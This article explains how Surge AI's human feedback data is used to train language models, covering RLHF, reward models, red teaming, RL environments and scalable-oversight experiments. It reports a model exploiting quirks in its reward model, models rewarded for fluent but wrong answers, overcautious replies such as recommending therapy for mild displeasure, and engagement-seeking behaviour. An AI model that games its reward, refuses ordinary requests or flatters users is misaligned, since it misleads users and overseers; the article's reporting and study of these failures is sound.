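# Surge AI and the human feedback data it supplies to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

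## Surge AI and how human feedback trains a language model

Surge AI is an American company that sells human feedback data, which consists of people's judgments, written answers and corrections. AI developers use this data to train and test their models. Edwin Chen founded the company in 2020 and remains its chief executive. Its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are frontier laboratories, meaning companies that build the most capable AI models. Surge works under non-disclosure agreements and discloses little about individual customers, so outsiders know far more about the methods that use its data than about any single contract.

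### Chen and the founding of Surge

Chen studied mathematics and linguistics at MIT and then spent about a decade on machine learning at companies including Google, Facebook and Twitter. Much of his work there concerned content moderation and recommendations, which depend on models trained on thousands of labels, such as a person's judgment that a post is spam or hate speech. In the blog post that launched the company, *Surge* (2020), Chen wrote that getting trustworthy labels had been one of his biggest obstacles at all three companies. In-house teams had months-long backlogs and sometimes worked in Excel, which made quality hard to monitor. Outside suppliers were worse. His team would wait three months for 10,000 rows of labelled text and then find that half the labels were spam. He built his own rating platforms at YouTube and Twitter, and Surge was an attempt to turn them into a business.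 These figures come from a sales pitch, so they are best read as Chen's account of the problem he was offering to solve.

He has given two reasons for starting Surge when he did. In a 2020 post he pointed to the pandemic, which had left many educated people out of work or stuck at home. In *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (Lenny's Podcast, 2025), he said he had started Surge a month after OpenAI launched GPT-3, an early large language model, because models that could code or write poetry would need a new kind of data. Both may be true, but the 2020 post does not mention GPT-3, and the work it describes is mostly of an older sort, such as labelling images and text, moderating content and phoning businesses to gather information.

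Chen funded the company's start with a couple of million dollars of his savings, according to Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile from the research arm of a venture capital firm. His first engineer, Andrew Mauboussin, who had led spam and integrity work at Twitter, joined in August 2020. The company then grew past $1 billion in yearly revenue without outside investors, according to Palazzolo and Weinberg's *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, published by the technology news site The Information in June 2025.

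Surge has a small staff. Most of the annotators, who produce the data, are contractors whom a subsidiary called DataAnnotation recruits and pays. The subsidiary's website does not name Surge. Contrary Research puts the workforce at more than a million people in 50 countries. Applicants take tests that imitate the paid work, and Surge uses hidden quizzes, manual reviews and performance-tracking software to keep checking those it accepts. In August 2026 DataAnnotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance.

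### Example answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It gains a great deal of knowledge this way, but it does not reliably answer questions. Laboratories train it to do so in a later stage called post-training, and most of what Surge now sells is for this stage.

The simplest product is a set of example answers. An annotator writes a good reply to a prompt, or corrects a poor one, and the laboratory trains the model to imitate the result. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On Lenny's Podcast, Chen compared it to copying a master. Surge AI's *Products* also offers demonstrations of longer activities, which teach a model to use a computer or navigate the web.

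Example answers are slow to write, and many requests have no single right answer to copy. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write the best one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a language model.

### One prompt through RLHF

Suppose a user asks for a short email telling a landlord that the heating has failed. The model produces two answers. Answer A describes the fault and asks for a repair date. Answer B is longer, sounds more forceful and cites a housing law that does not exist. An annotator reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one preference comparison.

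*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected human feedback in its early work. People chatted with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, online marketplaces for paid tasks and freelance work, so the paper documents the method but is not evidence about Surge.

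A laboratory cannot ask a person about every answer that a model gives during training. It therefore uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and gives the answer a score. (Anthropic's researchers call it a preference model.) The scores have a precise meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

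P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the exponent is −1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the result is 1 divided by 1.37, or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73% of annotators will choose A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of three points would give about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

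The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired contests. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as the standard basis for reward models. Each contestant has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If strength is e raised to the score, A's strength is 7.39 and B's is 2.72, so A's chance of winning is 7.39 out of 10.11, or again 73%.

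At first the reward model's scores are close to useless. Training corrects them with a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice. When the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total penalty over all the comparisons, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected answers.

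The main model then writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Bai and colleagues repeated this over 137,000 prompts from their conversations and 369,000 that a language model had written. They also subtracted a small penalty from the score for how far the main model had drifted from its starting version. The penalty was usually less than 0.1 of a point, and they suspected that they could have left it out.

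Training steers the main model toward answers that the reward model scores highly, but the reward model predicts annotators' choices imperfectly, and annotators make mistakes of their own. Anthropic's workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. In one test the reward model scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. An annotator who did not check the housing law in answer B might well have chosen it, and training would then have made the model more likely to write similar answers.

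Comparisons also become less useful as the model improves. To study this, Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the main model against only one of the two. Both reward models' scores rose together at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, with the reward model used in training showing improvement that the other did not. The main model had begun to exploit quirks in the reward model it was trained against. The researchers responded by collecting human comparisons of the improved model's answers roughly every week and retraining. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, workers preferred the model trained partly on these fresh comparisons. A laboratory that works this way needs a steady supply of annotators, which helps to explain why data companies have repeat customers.

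### Red-teaming conversations

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model behave badly so that its developer can record and correct the failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts on Anthropic's models by 324 workers, again from Mechanical Turk and Upwork. Workers first wrote down what they planned to try. At every turn they saw two replies and marked the more harmful one, which produced data much like the comparisons above. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

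To turn such a conversation into training data, the laboratory labels the reply that the worker marked as more harmful as rejected and the other as preferred. A reward model trained on these pairs gives low scores to harmful replies, and the laboratory then trains the main model to write replies that score well. Ganguli and colleagues also used the scores without further training the main model. They had it write 16 replies and showed only the two that scored as least harmful.

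Because workers always steered towards the worse reply, the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of how to handle a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues found that some of their models reacted to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for instance by recommending therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure. The Korean company Naver also collected examples of good replies. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes how its annotators scored several replies to each attack, which produced ranked pairs for RLHF. If no reply earned full marks, the annotator wrote a safe and helpful one for use in supervised fine-tuning.

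Red-teaming conversations can serve as test data too. In *STAR* (2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations, each aimed at a single rule in a model's safety policy. Two annotators rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and an arbitrator stepped in when their ratings differed by two or more points. Ratings like these let a developer compare models, or versions of one model, rule by rule. The developer has to keep the test conversations out of training, because otherwise a good result may only mean that the model was trained on the same questions.

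Surge has also sold red teaming. Contrary Research describes a service in which annotators tried to get a model to break its safety rules and then advised on fixes. Surge's product page has no separate heading for red teaming and mentions safety only as one of the things that human evaluators judge.

### Rubrics and RL environments

RLHF needs a person to choose between the answers in each new pair. With a rubric, an expert writes a list of criteria and their point values in advance, and software can then apply it to any number of answers. Surge AI gives the example of a biography of Shakespeare that earns five points for tracing his path from Stratford to the Globe and loses five for missing his mystery. The company also sells verifiers, which automatically check whether a result is correct. These suit code or arithmetic, but a criterion like Shakespeare's "mystery" still requires someone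 to decide what counts.

An RL environment puts such scoring inside a simulated workplace. On Lenny's Podcast, Chen described one that simulates a start-up with emails, chat threads, support tickets and a code base. A cloud service fails, and the model has to find out why and fix it. In a simpler case, a financial analyst builds a spreadsheet and the tools needed to fill it in, and the model's reward depends on whether cell B22 ends up with the correct profit figure. The model often takes dozens of steps, and training makes the successful sequences more likely. Chen added that checking only the final cell can mislead, since a model may fail 50 times and then hit the right number by luck. He wants the scoring to cover the steps as well.

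Here, experts and engineers design the task, the tools and the reward, and annotators no longer compare answers one pair at a time. In a job advertisement for an *RL Environments Architect*, Surge AI asks for experience in building simulators and good instincts in designing reward functions, the rules that turn a result into a score.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that this works. The researchers built an environment that simulates a customer support organisation, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records and other entities. A task counts as solved only if the model meets every criterion in a rubric written by experts. In February 2026 the leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, solved fewer than 35% of the tasks. The researchers then trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on the environment, and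 its pass rate on tasks held back from training rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved by between 4.5% and 7.4% on three outside benchmarks. That result is more persuasive, because everyone who wrote the paper, including Chen, works for Surge, which sells such environments. The experiment does not show how much Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would gain, since their models start from a higher level and they have environments of their own.

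### From labels to simulated workplaces

Surge's product has changed with these methods. Contrary Research divides the history into labelled datasets from 2020 to 2022, post-training data such as example answers and preference comparisons from 2022 to 2024, and RL environments since then. Surge had a group dedicated to environments by September 2025. The periods overlap, and Surge still lists supervised fine-tuning and RLHF data alongside rubrics, human evaluation and work in more than 70 languages. Chen says environments complement the older methods.

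By August 2026 Surge was marketing RL environments as its biggest product. It also sells ready-made datasets. Surge's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* lists coding tasks set in complete code bases, command-line tasks with hidden checks, and questions about invoices, medical records and charts. Selected laboratories may train on a full dataset first and pay only if their model improves on the measures they care about. Surge's *Frontier Data for Enterprise* describes a newer line that offers the same services to ordinary businesses that want to test or adapt a model for their own work.

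The simulated jobs have become more specialised. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from late October, has 50 environments containing 1,789 files in total. In one, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that she would meet the residence test for a tax break on the gain on either date, but it did not warn her that she would stop meeting the test around the end of August 2027. She had not asked about this, but a tax adviser would be expected to mention it.

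## What the laboratories' own papers say about Surge AI's work

The best evidence about Surge's early work comes from research papers by its customers. The OpenAI and Anthropic researchers who wrote them had commissioned and used the data. They had little to gain from flattering a supplier, but they did have an interest in presenting their data as good. The papers describe research projects, so they contain little about the data behind commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

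### School mathematics for OpenAI

In 2021 language models could write fluent prose but often failed at sums that take several steps. To study this weakness, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model must work out how many each person gets. The problems take two to eight steps, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them.

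OpenAI began collecting GSM8K with freelancers on Upwork, who produced about a thousand problems with written solutions. It then worked with Surge to scale up the collection. Cobbe and colleagues do not give Surge's exact share, but the dataset's final size suggests that Surge collected most of it. They thank Surge's team for "performing the GSM8K data collection". GPT-3 generated sample questions, which contractors could use unchanged, alter or ignore. OpenAI also measured how similar the problems were and warned contractors who were reusing a template.

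Once GSM8K was complete, OpenAI had workers solve every problem again, with nobody given a problem they had written. Any problem whose new answer differed from the original was repaired or discarded. In a further round on a smaller subset, contractors still disagreed about 1.7% of the problems. The researchers estimated from this that 1.7% contained serious errors or ambiguities, and said more might contain subtle ones. They cite a finding that about 30% of MathQA, an earlier dataset, had inconsistencies. The low figure for GSM8K reflects both OpenAI's checks and the quality of Surge's workers, and the paper gives no way to separate their effects.

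A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 20.6% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning on the written solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer. The researchers also used the same human work to train a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. To produce its training data, a model attempted each of the 7,500 training problems 100 times, and software marked each attempt right or wrong by its final answer. Letting the verifier choose among 100 attempts at each test problem helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. This method only worked because every problem had one correct answer that a person had already supplied.

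### Web research for OpenAI

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI again started with contractors from Upwork and then brought in Surge to expand. Ten Upwork contractors provided about 25% of the data and 46 Surge contractors about 75%. The five most productive contractors supplied about half of the total.

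The contractors had two tasks. In a demonstration, which took about 15 minutes, an annotator researched a question in a simplified browser, collected useful passages and wrote an answer from them. The model learned to imitate both the browsing and the writing from about 6,200 demonstrations. In a comparison, which took about 10 minutes, an annotator read two answers with their references and decided which was more useful overall. OpenAI designed a long procedure in which the annotator could rate how trustworthy each source was, mark how well the references supported each claim, and score the answers on several criteria before reaching a verdict. Most of these steps were optional in nine out of ten comparisons, and the training used only the verdict. At these average times, the 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons amount to roughly 5,100 hours of work.

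Annotators judged whether each claim was common knowledge or was supported by a reliable reference, which is easier to do consistently than finding out for themselves whether an answer was true. OpenAI's researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and agreed with the contractors 74% of the time, while contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers later agreed with their own workers less often, 63% of the time, but the tasks were different.

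The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one scored highest by a reward model trained on the comparisons. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues concluded that the comparisons were essential, because a model that only imitates people should not be expected to exceed 50%.

OpenAI's WebGPT paper thanks Surge for help with data collection, in particular Edwin Chen, Andrew Mauboussin, Craig Pettit and Bradley Webb, and lists 25 Surge contractors by name. Surge found and supplied capable people. OpenAI built the browser, wrote the instructions, gave prospective contractors a paid trial and checked their trial work by hand.

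### Where Anthropic's 2022 datasets came from

Anthropic released two large collections of human feedback data in 2022, one of ordinary conversations and one of red-teaming attempts. Anthropic's own descriptions suggest that Surge's annotators did not produce them, although Surge has published a case study about its work for Anthropic.

Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues used to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Anthropic also hired people on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour and found it easier to encourage very careful work. It selected a core group of Mechanical Turk workers by reading their conversations, and kept in touch with them by email and Slack. Anthropic's own staff therefore did much of the work that Surge offers to do for its customers.

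The red-teaming data came from 324 people who attacked Anthropic's models, 307 of them from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Ganguli and colleagues published a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins, in which they said that Anthropic had collected the data directly from these people rather than through third parties, using an interface it had built itself. Neither paper's acknowledgements mention Surge.

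After the attacks, Anthropic had three people review each of 1,000 conversations, rating how successful the attack was and tagging the type of harm. It used only Upwork workers for this, because reading other people's attacks could be distressing and it had a closer relationship with that group. The reviewers often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement among the reviewers and one of the researchers was 0.32. It rose to 0.55 when the team simplified the ratings to success or failure and counted only the reviewers.

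The red-teaming paper also suggests why a laboratory might pay a specialist supplier. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. A few repeatedly used a template that asked for a word insulting a given group and starting with a given letter, because Mechanical Turk paid by the task and repetition was quick. Others asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Anthropic did not know whether these workers had the expertise to judge the replies. Payments to workers came to at least $60,000, and the researchers estimated that engineering, training and running the models brought the full cost to at least ten times that.

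### The sandwiching experiment

Bai and colleagues had also noticed that once a model's errors become subtle enough, annotators stop catching them and training no longer discourages them. This is part of a wider problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise an AI system that is better than its supervisors at the task. Surge's best-documented work for Anthropic was an experiment on this problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists Chen and two of his Surge colleagues, Craig Pettit and Scott Heiner, among its core contributors.

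The experiment follows a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that was trained on both good research and a lot of nonsense. Everyone would be in the same position with a model that knew more than any expert, except that no one could tell them afterwards whether they had succeeded.

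Bowman and colleagues simplified this design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

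Surge recruited and trained ten participants, five for each set of questions, and paid them at least $20 an hour. Each participant answered 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF, and then a different 100 without it. They could question the assistant however they liked, and could clear the conversation if they thought it was sticking to a mistake. They gave a confidence level with every answer, and the researchers also combined each group's answers in a vote weighted by confidence.

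| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57% | 49% |
| Four people voting, unaided | 66% | 50% |
| Model, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best result | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people voting, with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Human experts (published estimates, no time limit on QuALITY) | 90% | 94% |

The model did best when it wrote out 20 lines of reasoning for each question and a reward model chose one as the basis for the answer. People working with the model still beat that score by about ten percentage points on both tests, and they did far better than they had alone. The QuALITY result fits the sandwich design better than the MMLU result, because on MMLU four unaided people voting together already matched the model's best score.

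The participants' notes explain some of the improvement. On MMLU they learned to trust the assistant with facts but not with arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each of the four options as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. On QuALITY they asked for a quotation from the story and searched the text to check that it was real.

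The figures leave out two of the ten participants. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both well above the model's best result. The researchers could not rule out cheating, but other contact with the pair suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at reading quickly. Excluding them made sense because the experiment requires people who know less than the model. Counting them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, still below the model's best. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to see whether the assistant fails to help some people at all.

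The researchers list other limits. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, but nobody could provide those answers if the model's knowledge exceeded every expert's. Seeing the answers seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model's training data probably included similar ones. The model may also have had knowledge that it would not produce in conversation. The most serious limit was overconfidence. On MMLU, the group vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. Participants sometimes believed false claims because the assistant made them sound plausible. The researchers concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

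The statement of contributions credits Chen, Pettit and Heiner with recruiting and managing the participants. Samuel Bowman of Anthropic led the project and did most of the experimental work. Co-authorship therefore shows that Surge and Anthropic worked closely together, but not that Surge devised the experiment. The researchers also praised the participants, who each sent in several pages of questions and comments. Three of the ten names also appear among the Surge contractors in OpenAI's WebGPT paper, so Surge seems to have given some of the same trusted people work for two competing laboratories.

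### AI feedback in place of human labels

In December 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method that replaces human judgments of harm with those of an AI model guided by a short list of written principles. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. Anthropic uses the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. The model then produces pairs of answers to harmful requests, and an AI model picks the answer in each pair that better follows a principle. Anthropic trains the reward model on these choices, as it would on human preference comparisons.

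With this method, Anthropic still used people's comparisons to teach helpfulness, and people still wrote the principles and many of the harmful requests. The earlier dataset that Bai and colleagues describe contained about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, so using AI feedback only for harmlessness would have replaced a little over a quarter of them. A laboratory that adopts the method has less reason to buy large numbers of routine judgments about harm, but it still needs people for questions that a list of principles does not settle, and to check the AI model's judgments.

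### System cards and Surge's benchmarks

OpenAI's 2021 papers named the suppliers of their data, and the WebGPT paper also gave the number of contractors from each. System cards, the documents that accompany commercial models, can be much less specific. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) mentions supervised fine-tuning and RLHF but not who produced the data for them. The three research papers above that credit Surge come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are not evidence that Surge worked for Google.

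In 2026 model releases also began to name Surge for its benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. According to Surge AI, Anthropic's system card for the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cites two of them, GDP.pdf and Riemann-bench. Surge AI also reports that OpenAI published a GDP.pdf score of 30.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the lowest on a list that included 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions. Surge is advertising its own work in both cases, but anyone can check these statements against the laboratories' releases. They indicate that the laboratories consider the tests worth running, but don't show that they buy training data from Surge.

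GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on documents such as loan agreements, hospital discharge summaries and wiring diagrams. Doctors, lawyers, insurance adjusters and other professionals wrote and graded the tasks. Surge AI's *Riemann-bench* contains advanced mathematics problems from professors, graduate students and former Olympiad medallists. GPT-5.6 Sol leads it with 74.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.6%.

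Surge grades models made by companies it also wants as customers. Its catalogue of ready-made training data includes questions about invoices, medical records and charts, which are close to what GDP.pdf, the test Surge designed, covers. A low score shows a laboratory a weakness that Surge can offer to fix. If the laboratory then buys similar data, its model's score may rise by more than the model's ability to do the work. Surge also has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing a large customer. There is no sign that it has tilted any results, but its design choices do affect them. In the first results Surge published, GPT-5.5 solved 25% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 23%, counting a task as solved only if the answer met all its criteria. Claude met a very slightly higher average share of the criteria, 76.9% against 76.8%.

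Small differences in scores on this test mean little. With 100 tasks, chance in the selection of tasks could easily move a score by five points. On Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard, models scoring from 30.6% to 35% share first place.

Outsiders can check some of this, because Surge has released example tasks, a paper and a dataset. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also publishes GDP.pdf scores, but it copies them from Surge's leaderboard, so they do not confirm Surge's results. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* is more useful because the company runs its own version of the test. Its highest score was 33.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, while the highest on Surge's leaderboard was 35%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The test was about equally hard for the best models in both versions, though a different model came first in each.

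## What Surge AI and Edwin Chen say the laboratories do with human data

Surge has published one detailed description of its work on Claude, a case study meant to attract other customers. Chen has said much more in interviews about how laboratories use human data, but usually without naming them.

### The Anthropic case study

An older Surge AI listing credits the case study to Andrew Mauboussin, the company's first engineer, and Surge AI's blog dates it to 9 March 2023. Surge AI has since revised it. In one version the company compares Claude favourably with ChatGPT, and in another it says that Claude 3 surpasses GPT-4. Both versions explain why Anthropic came to Surge AI in exactly the same words, so that explanation is best read as describing early 2023.

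Surge AI says Anthropic was spending too much effort on running a workforce. Skilled people were hard to find, quality checks were hard to build, and making labelling tools took researchers away from research. According to Surge, Anthropic tried several crowdsourcing and labelling companies, found that they knew too little about language models, and turned to Surge after hearing of its work for other laboratories. This fits Anthropic's 2022 papers, which describe its own staff managing the workers. Surge's praise for the paper by Bai and colleagues could wrongly suggest that Surge supplied the paper's data.

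Surge lists five services that Anthropic used. It controlled the quality of the data, which matters because language models are very sensitive to bad data. It provided annotators with expertise in fields such as mathematics, coding, law and medicine. It let Anthropic's researchers start new jobs quickly, without spending months on guidelines, and connect their own tools to its platform for longer jobs. Its annotators red teamed Anthropic's safety defences. It also offered its experience of RLHF, which it says came from hundreds of internal experiments.

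In an endorsement of Surge, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan says that the company understands the challenges of training language models, that its platform suits the work, and that it is "an excellent partner to us in supporting our technical AI alignment research". He does not mention Claude or red teaming. Surge itself makes the bigger claims, including that Anthropic called its data a game changer and that the partnership enabled Anthropic to build one of the safest and most advanced models in the world. It gives no volumes, prices or comparison of Claude with and without its data. Kaplan's endorsement is good evidence that Anthropic was a satisfied customer, but little evidence of how much Claude improved.

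Matt and Rudolf, who considered starting a rival to Surge, have less of a stake in the company than Chen does. In *Why we’re not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*, they describe interviews with about 15 alignment researchers, most of whom needed human data. Many of the researchers spent a lot of time collecting it, but Matt and Rudolf attributed this largely to the messiness of dealing with people. They thought Surge's service was pretty good and likely to improve.

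Surge was still working with Anthropic in 2026. That September, Surge reported that it had built the human baseline for Anthropic's research on automated alignment researchers, meaning the human results against which an AI system's results can be judged. Surge recruited the human researchers and arranged expert review of their work. The research was probably a project in which Anthropic had Claude train other models, on its own, to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). As in the sandwiching experiment, Surge's job was to find and manage capable people.

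### How laboratories choose their data

Chen sells human data, so he gains if laboratories believe that good human judgment is scarce and worth paying for. He also works with several competing laboratories, which gives him a view of their work that few outsiders have.

On Lenny's Podcast, Chen described an almost endless series of choices that a laboratory faces. It has to decide how much of its data should come from people rather than models, and what to ask the people for. If it wants a model that is good at coding, it must choose whether to focus on the visible part of a website or the systems behind it, and whether to prioritize attractive design, efficiency or correctness. Team members may also differ on design, with one liking minimalism and another 3D animation. The laboratory must also decide whether to train for academic benchmarks that its researchers think are unimportant but its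 marketing department wants to advertise.

The host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked why Claude had been better than its rivals at coding and writing for so long. Chen said data was a big part of it, along with the goal the laboratory was training towards and the taste of the people making these choices. Chen agreed when Rachitsky concluded that Anthropic had grown essentially through better data. He did not say that the data came from Surge, or describe any particular dataset. He later said Anthropic took a more principled view of how its models should behave. Taste plausibly matters, but Chen offered no comparison that would separate its effect from that of Anthropic's algorithms or computing power.

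Surge also influences these choices, so a laboratory may be buying data that Surge advised it to buy. Some of Surge's researchers work directly with customers, telling them where their model lags behind competitors and designing datasets, tests and training techniques to fix this. Chen writes a long analysis of each new model for customers, sometimes presented as the work of a data science team.

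A laboratory can use the same human judgments to reward a model for good answers or to decide which of several versions of the model to release. For choosing a version, Chen favours having experts hold long conversations with the model, in which a physicist checks the equations and a programmer tests the code.

### Agreement and synthetic data

Data companies often check quality by giving several annotators the same task and measuring how often they agree. Chen argued in September 2025 on Gradient Dissent, a podcast from the software company Weights & Biases, that this fails for complex work such as poetry and mathematics. His favourite example is an eight-line poem about the moon. Annotators can easily agree on whether it has eight lines and contains the word "moon", but a poem can meet both requirements without being good. Two excellent judges might prefer different poems, and a company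 that kept only the unanimous choices would tend to keep the safest ones. In mathematics, four people can agree that a flawed proof is correct when only a fifth has noticed the mistake.

Chen says Surge collects thousands of signals about each worker, including keystrokes, speed and the results of reviews. Surge also trains models on people's work to see whether the models improve. Chen compares this to a search engine, which has to remove spam and also find the best page. Training a model is the most direct of these checks, but it depends on a good test of improvement. For example, if the test rewards ornate poems, the system will favour annotators who write them.

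Chen has a similar objection to synthetic data, which is training data written by models. According to the host's summary of his July 2025 interview with the venture capital podcast 20VC (2025), he said that models trained heavily on synthetic data do well only on problems that resemble benchmarks, and that some companies had trained on it for a year before they noticed the damage. He also said that a couple of thousand good human examples were worth more than 10 million synthetic ones.

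That ratio is too sweeping to take literally, because the value of an example depends on the task. Anthropic's Constitutional AI already used a model's judgments of harmlessness instead of human ones. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a small amount of expert work can improve a model substantially. In June 2026 Surge AI reported that training on 1,000 expert-written rubrics had made a 4-billion-parameter model as good at following instructions as one 60 times larger. Testing the ratio would also require training the same model on millions of synthetic examples.

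Chen gave more detail when Dan Shipper interviewed him for the media company Every (2026). He said that models are poor at imitating a particular person's conversations with an AI, so records of real conversations are useful. Emails, browsing and workplace messages could teach a model how someone writes and makes decisions. Surge already does similar work on personalisation.

### Leaderboards, engagement and environments

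Chen's sharpest criticism is of LMArena, a website where the public compares two models' answers and votes for one. He says that voters skim for a couple of seconds and choose whatever looks most impressive. On Lenny's Podcast, he said Surge's own data showed that the easiest way to climb the rankings was to add bold text, double the emojis and triple the length, even if the answer became wrong. He also said that researchers at the laboratories had told him they needed to climb the leaderboard to get promoted, although they expected this to make their models less accurate. Sales teams care about the rankings because business customers ask about them.

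In May 2026 Surge AI introduced one of its own alternatives, Antidote, a leaderboard on which doctors, lawyers and engineers judge which answer a user would still be happy with a month later. That is a better question than which answer looks good after two seconds, but it is harder to answer because the experts have to predict how the user will feel.

Chen worries that laboratories will train models to hold users' attention, as social media companies did with their feeds. He told Every that he once spent about 20 rounds revising an unimportant email because the model always had another suggestion. A newer Claude model told him after about three turns to stop and send it. Shipper said that he had seen little sign of ChatGPT or Claude trying to keep him engaged. Chen replied that one model, which he would not name, had given him advice about Tokyo and then offered "one weird trick" that locals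 use to stay warm. His examples show that some models behave this way, but not that a laboratory deliberately trained them to.

Chen gave a clearer example of a badly chosen target from Surge's tests of creative writing, in which some models put a metaphor in almost every sentence. He suspects that their training awarded points for literary imagery, which taught them to overuse it. Chen says that the better laboratories know a poem cannot be reduced to a checklist, but Surge's own rubrics are checklists too, even when experts write them. They also award points for listed qualities, so they could cause the same problem.

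RL environments avoid some of this because the model has to complete a task. Chen argues that people increasingly use models as agents with access to files, browsers and other tools, so training should resemble that work. He described an environment with 30 PDFs, 20 Word documents and a request to update a company's revenue forecast. One email contains early figures, and a later one from the same person corrects them. The model has to find both emails and use the corrected figures. Chen added that a model still needs basic skills, such as following instructions, before it can learn much from such an environment.

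Chen also said that training on office work had improved a model's coding, even though the environment involved no code. In August 2026 Surge AI put the gain at 5.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Chen says this is because both kinds of work involve searching through files, using tools and noticing when one document supersedes another. The models named in Surge's published training experiments, including Kimi, Qwen and Nemotron, have downloadable weights. Surge has published no comparable figures for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

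### Red teaming

Surge AI and Chen have said very little about what laboratories do with red-teaming data. In the case study's only sentence on the subject, Surge AI says that its annotators attack Anthropic's current defences to "uncover new holes to be patched". It does not say whether Anthropic patched the holes by retraining Claude, adding a filter or doing something else. Chen did not discuss red teaming with Every, or mention it when he described the main training methods on Lenny's Podcast.

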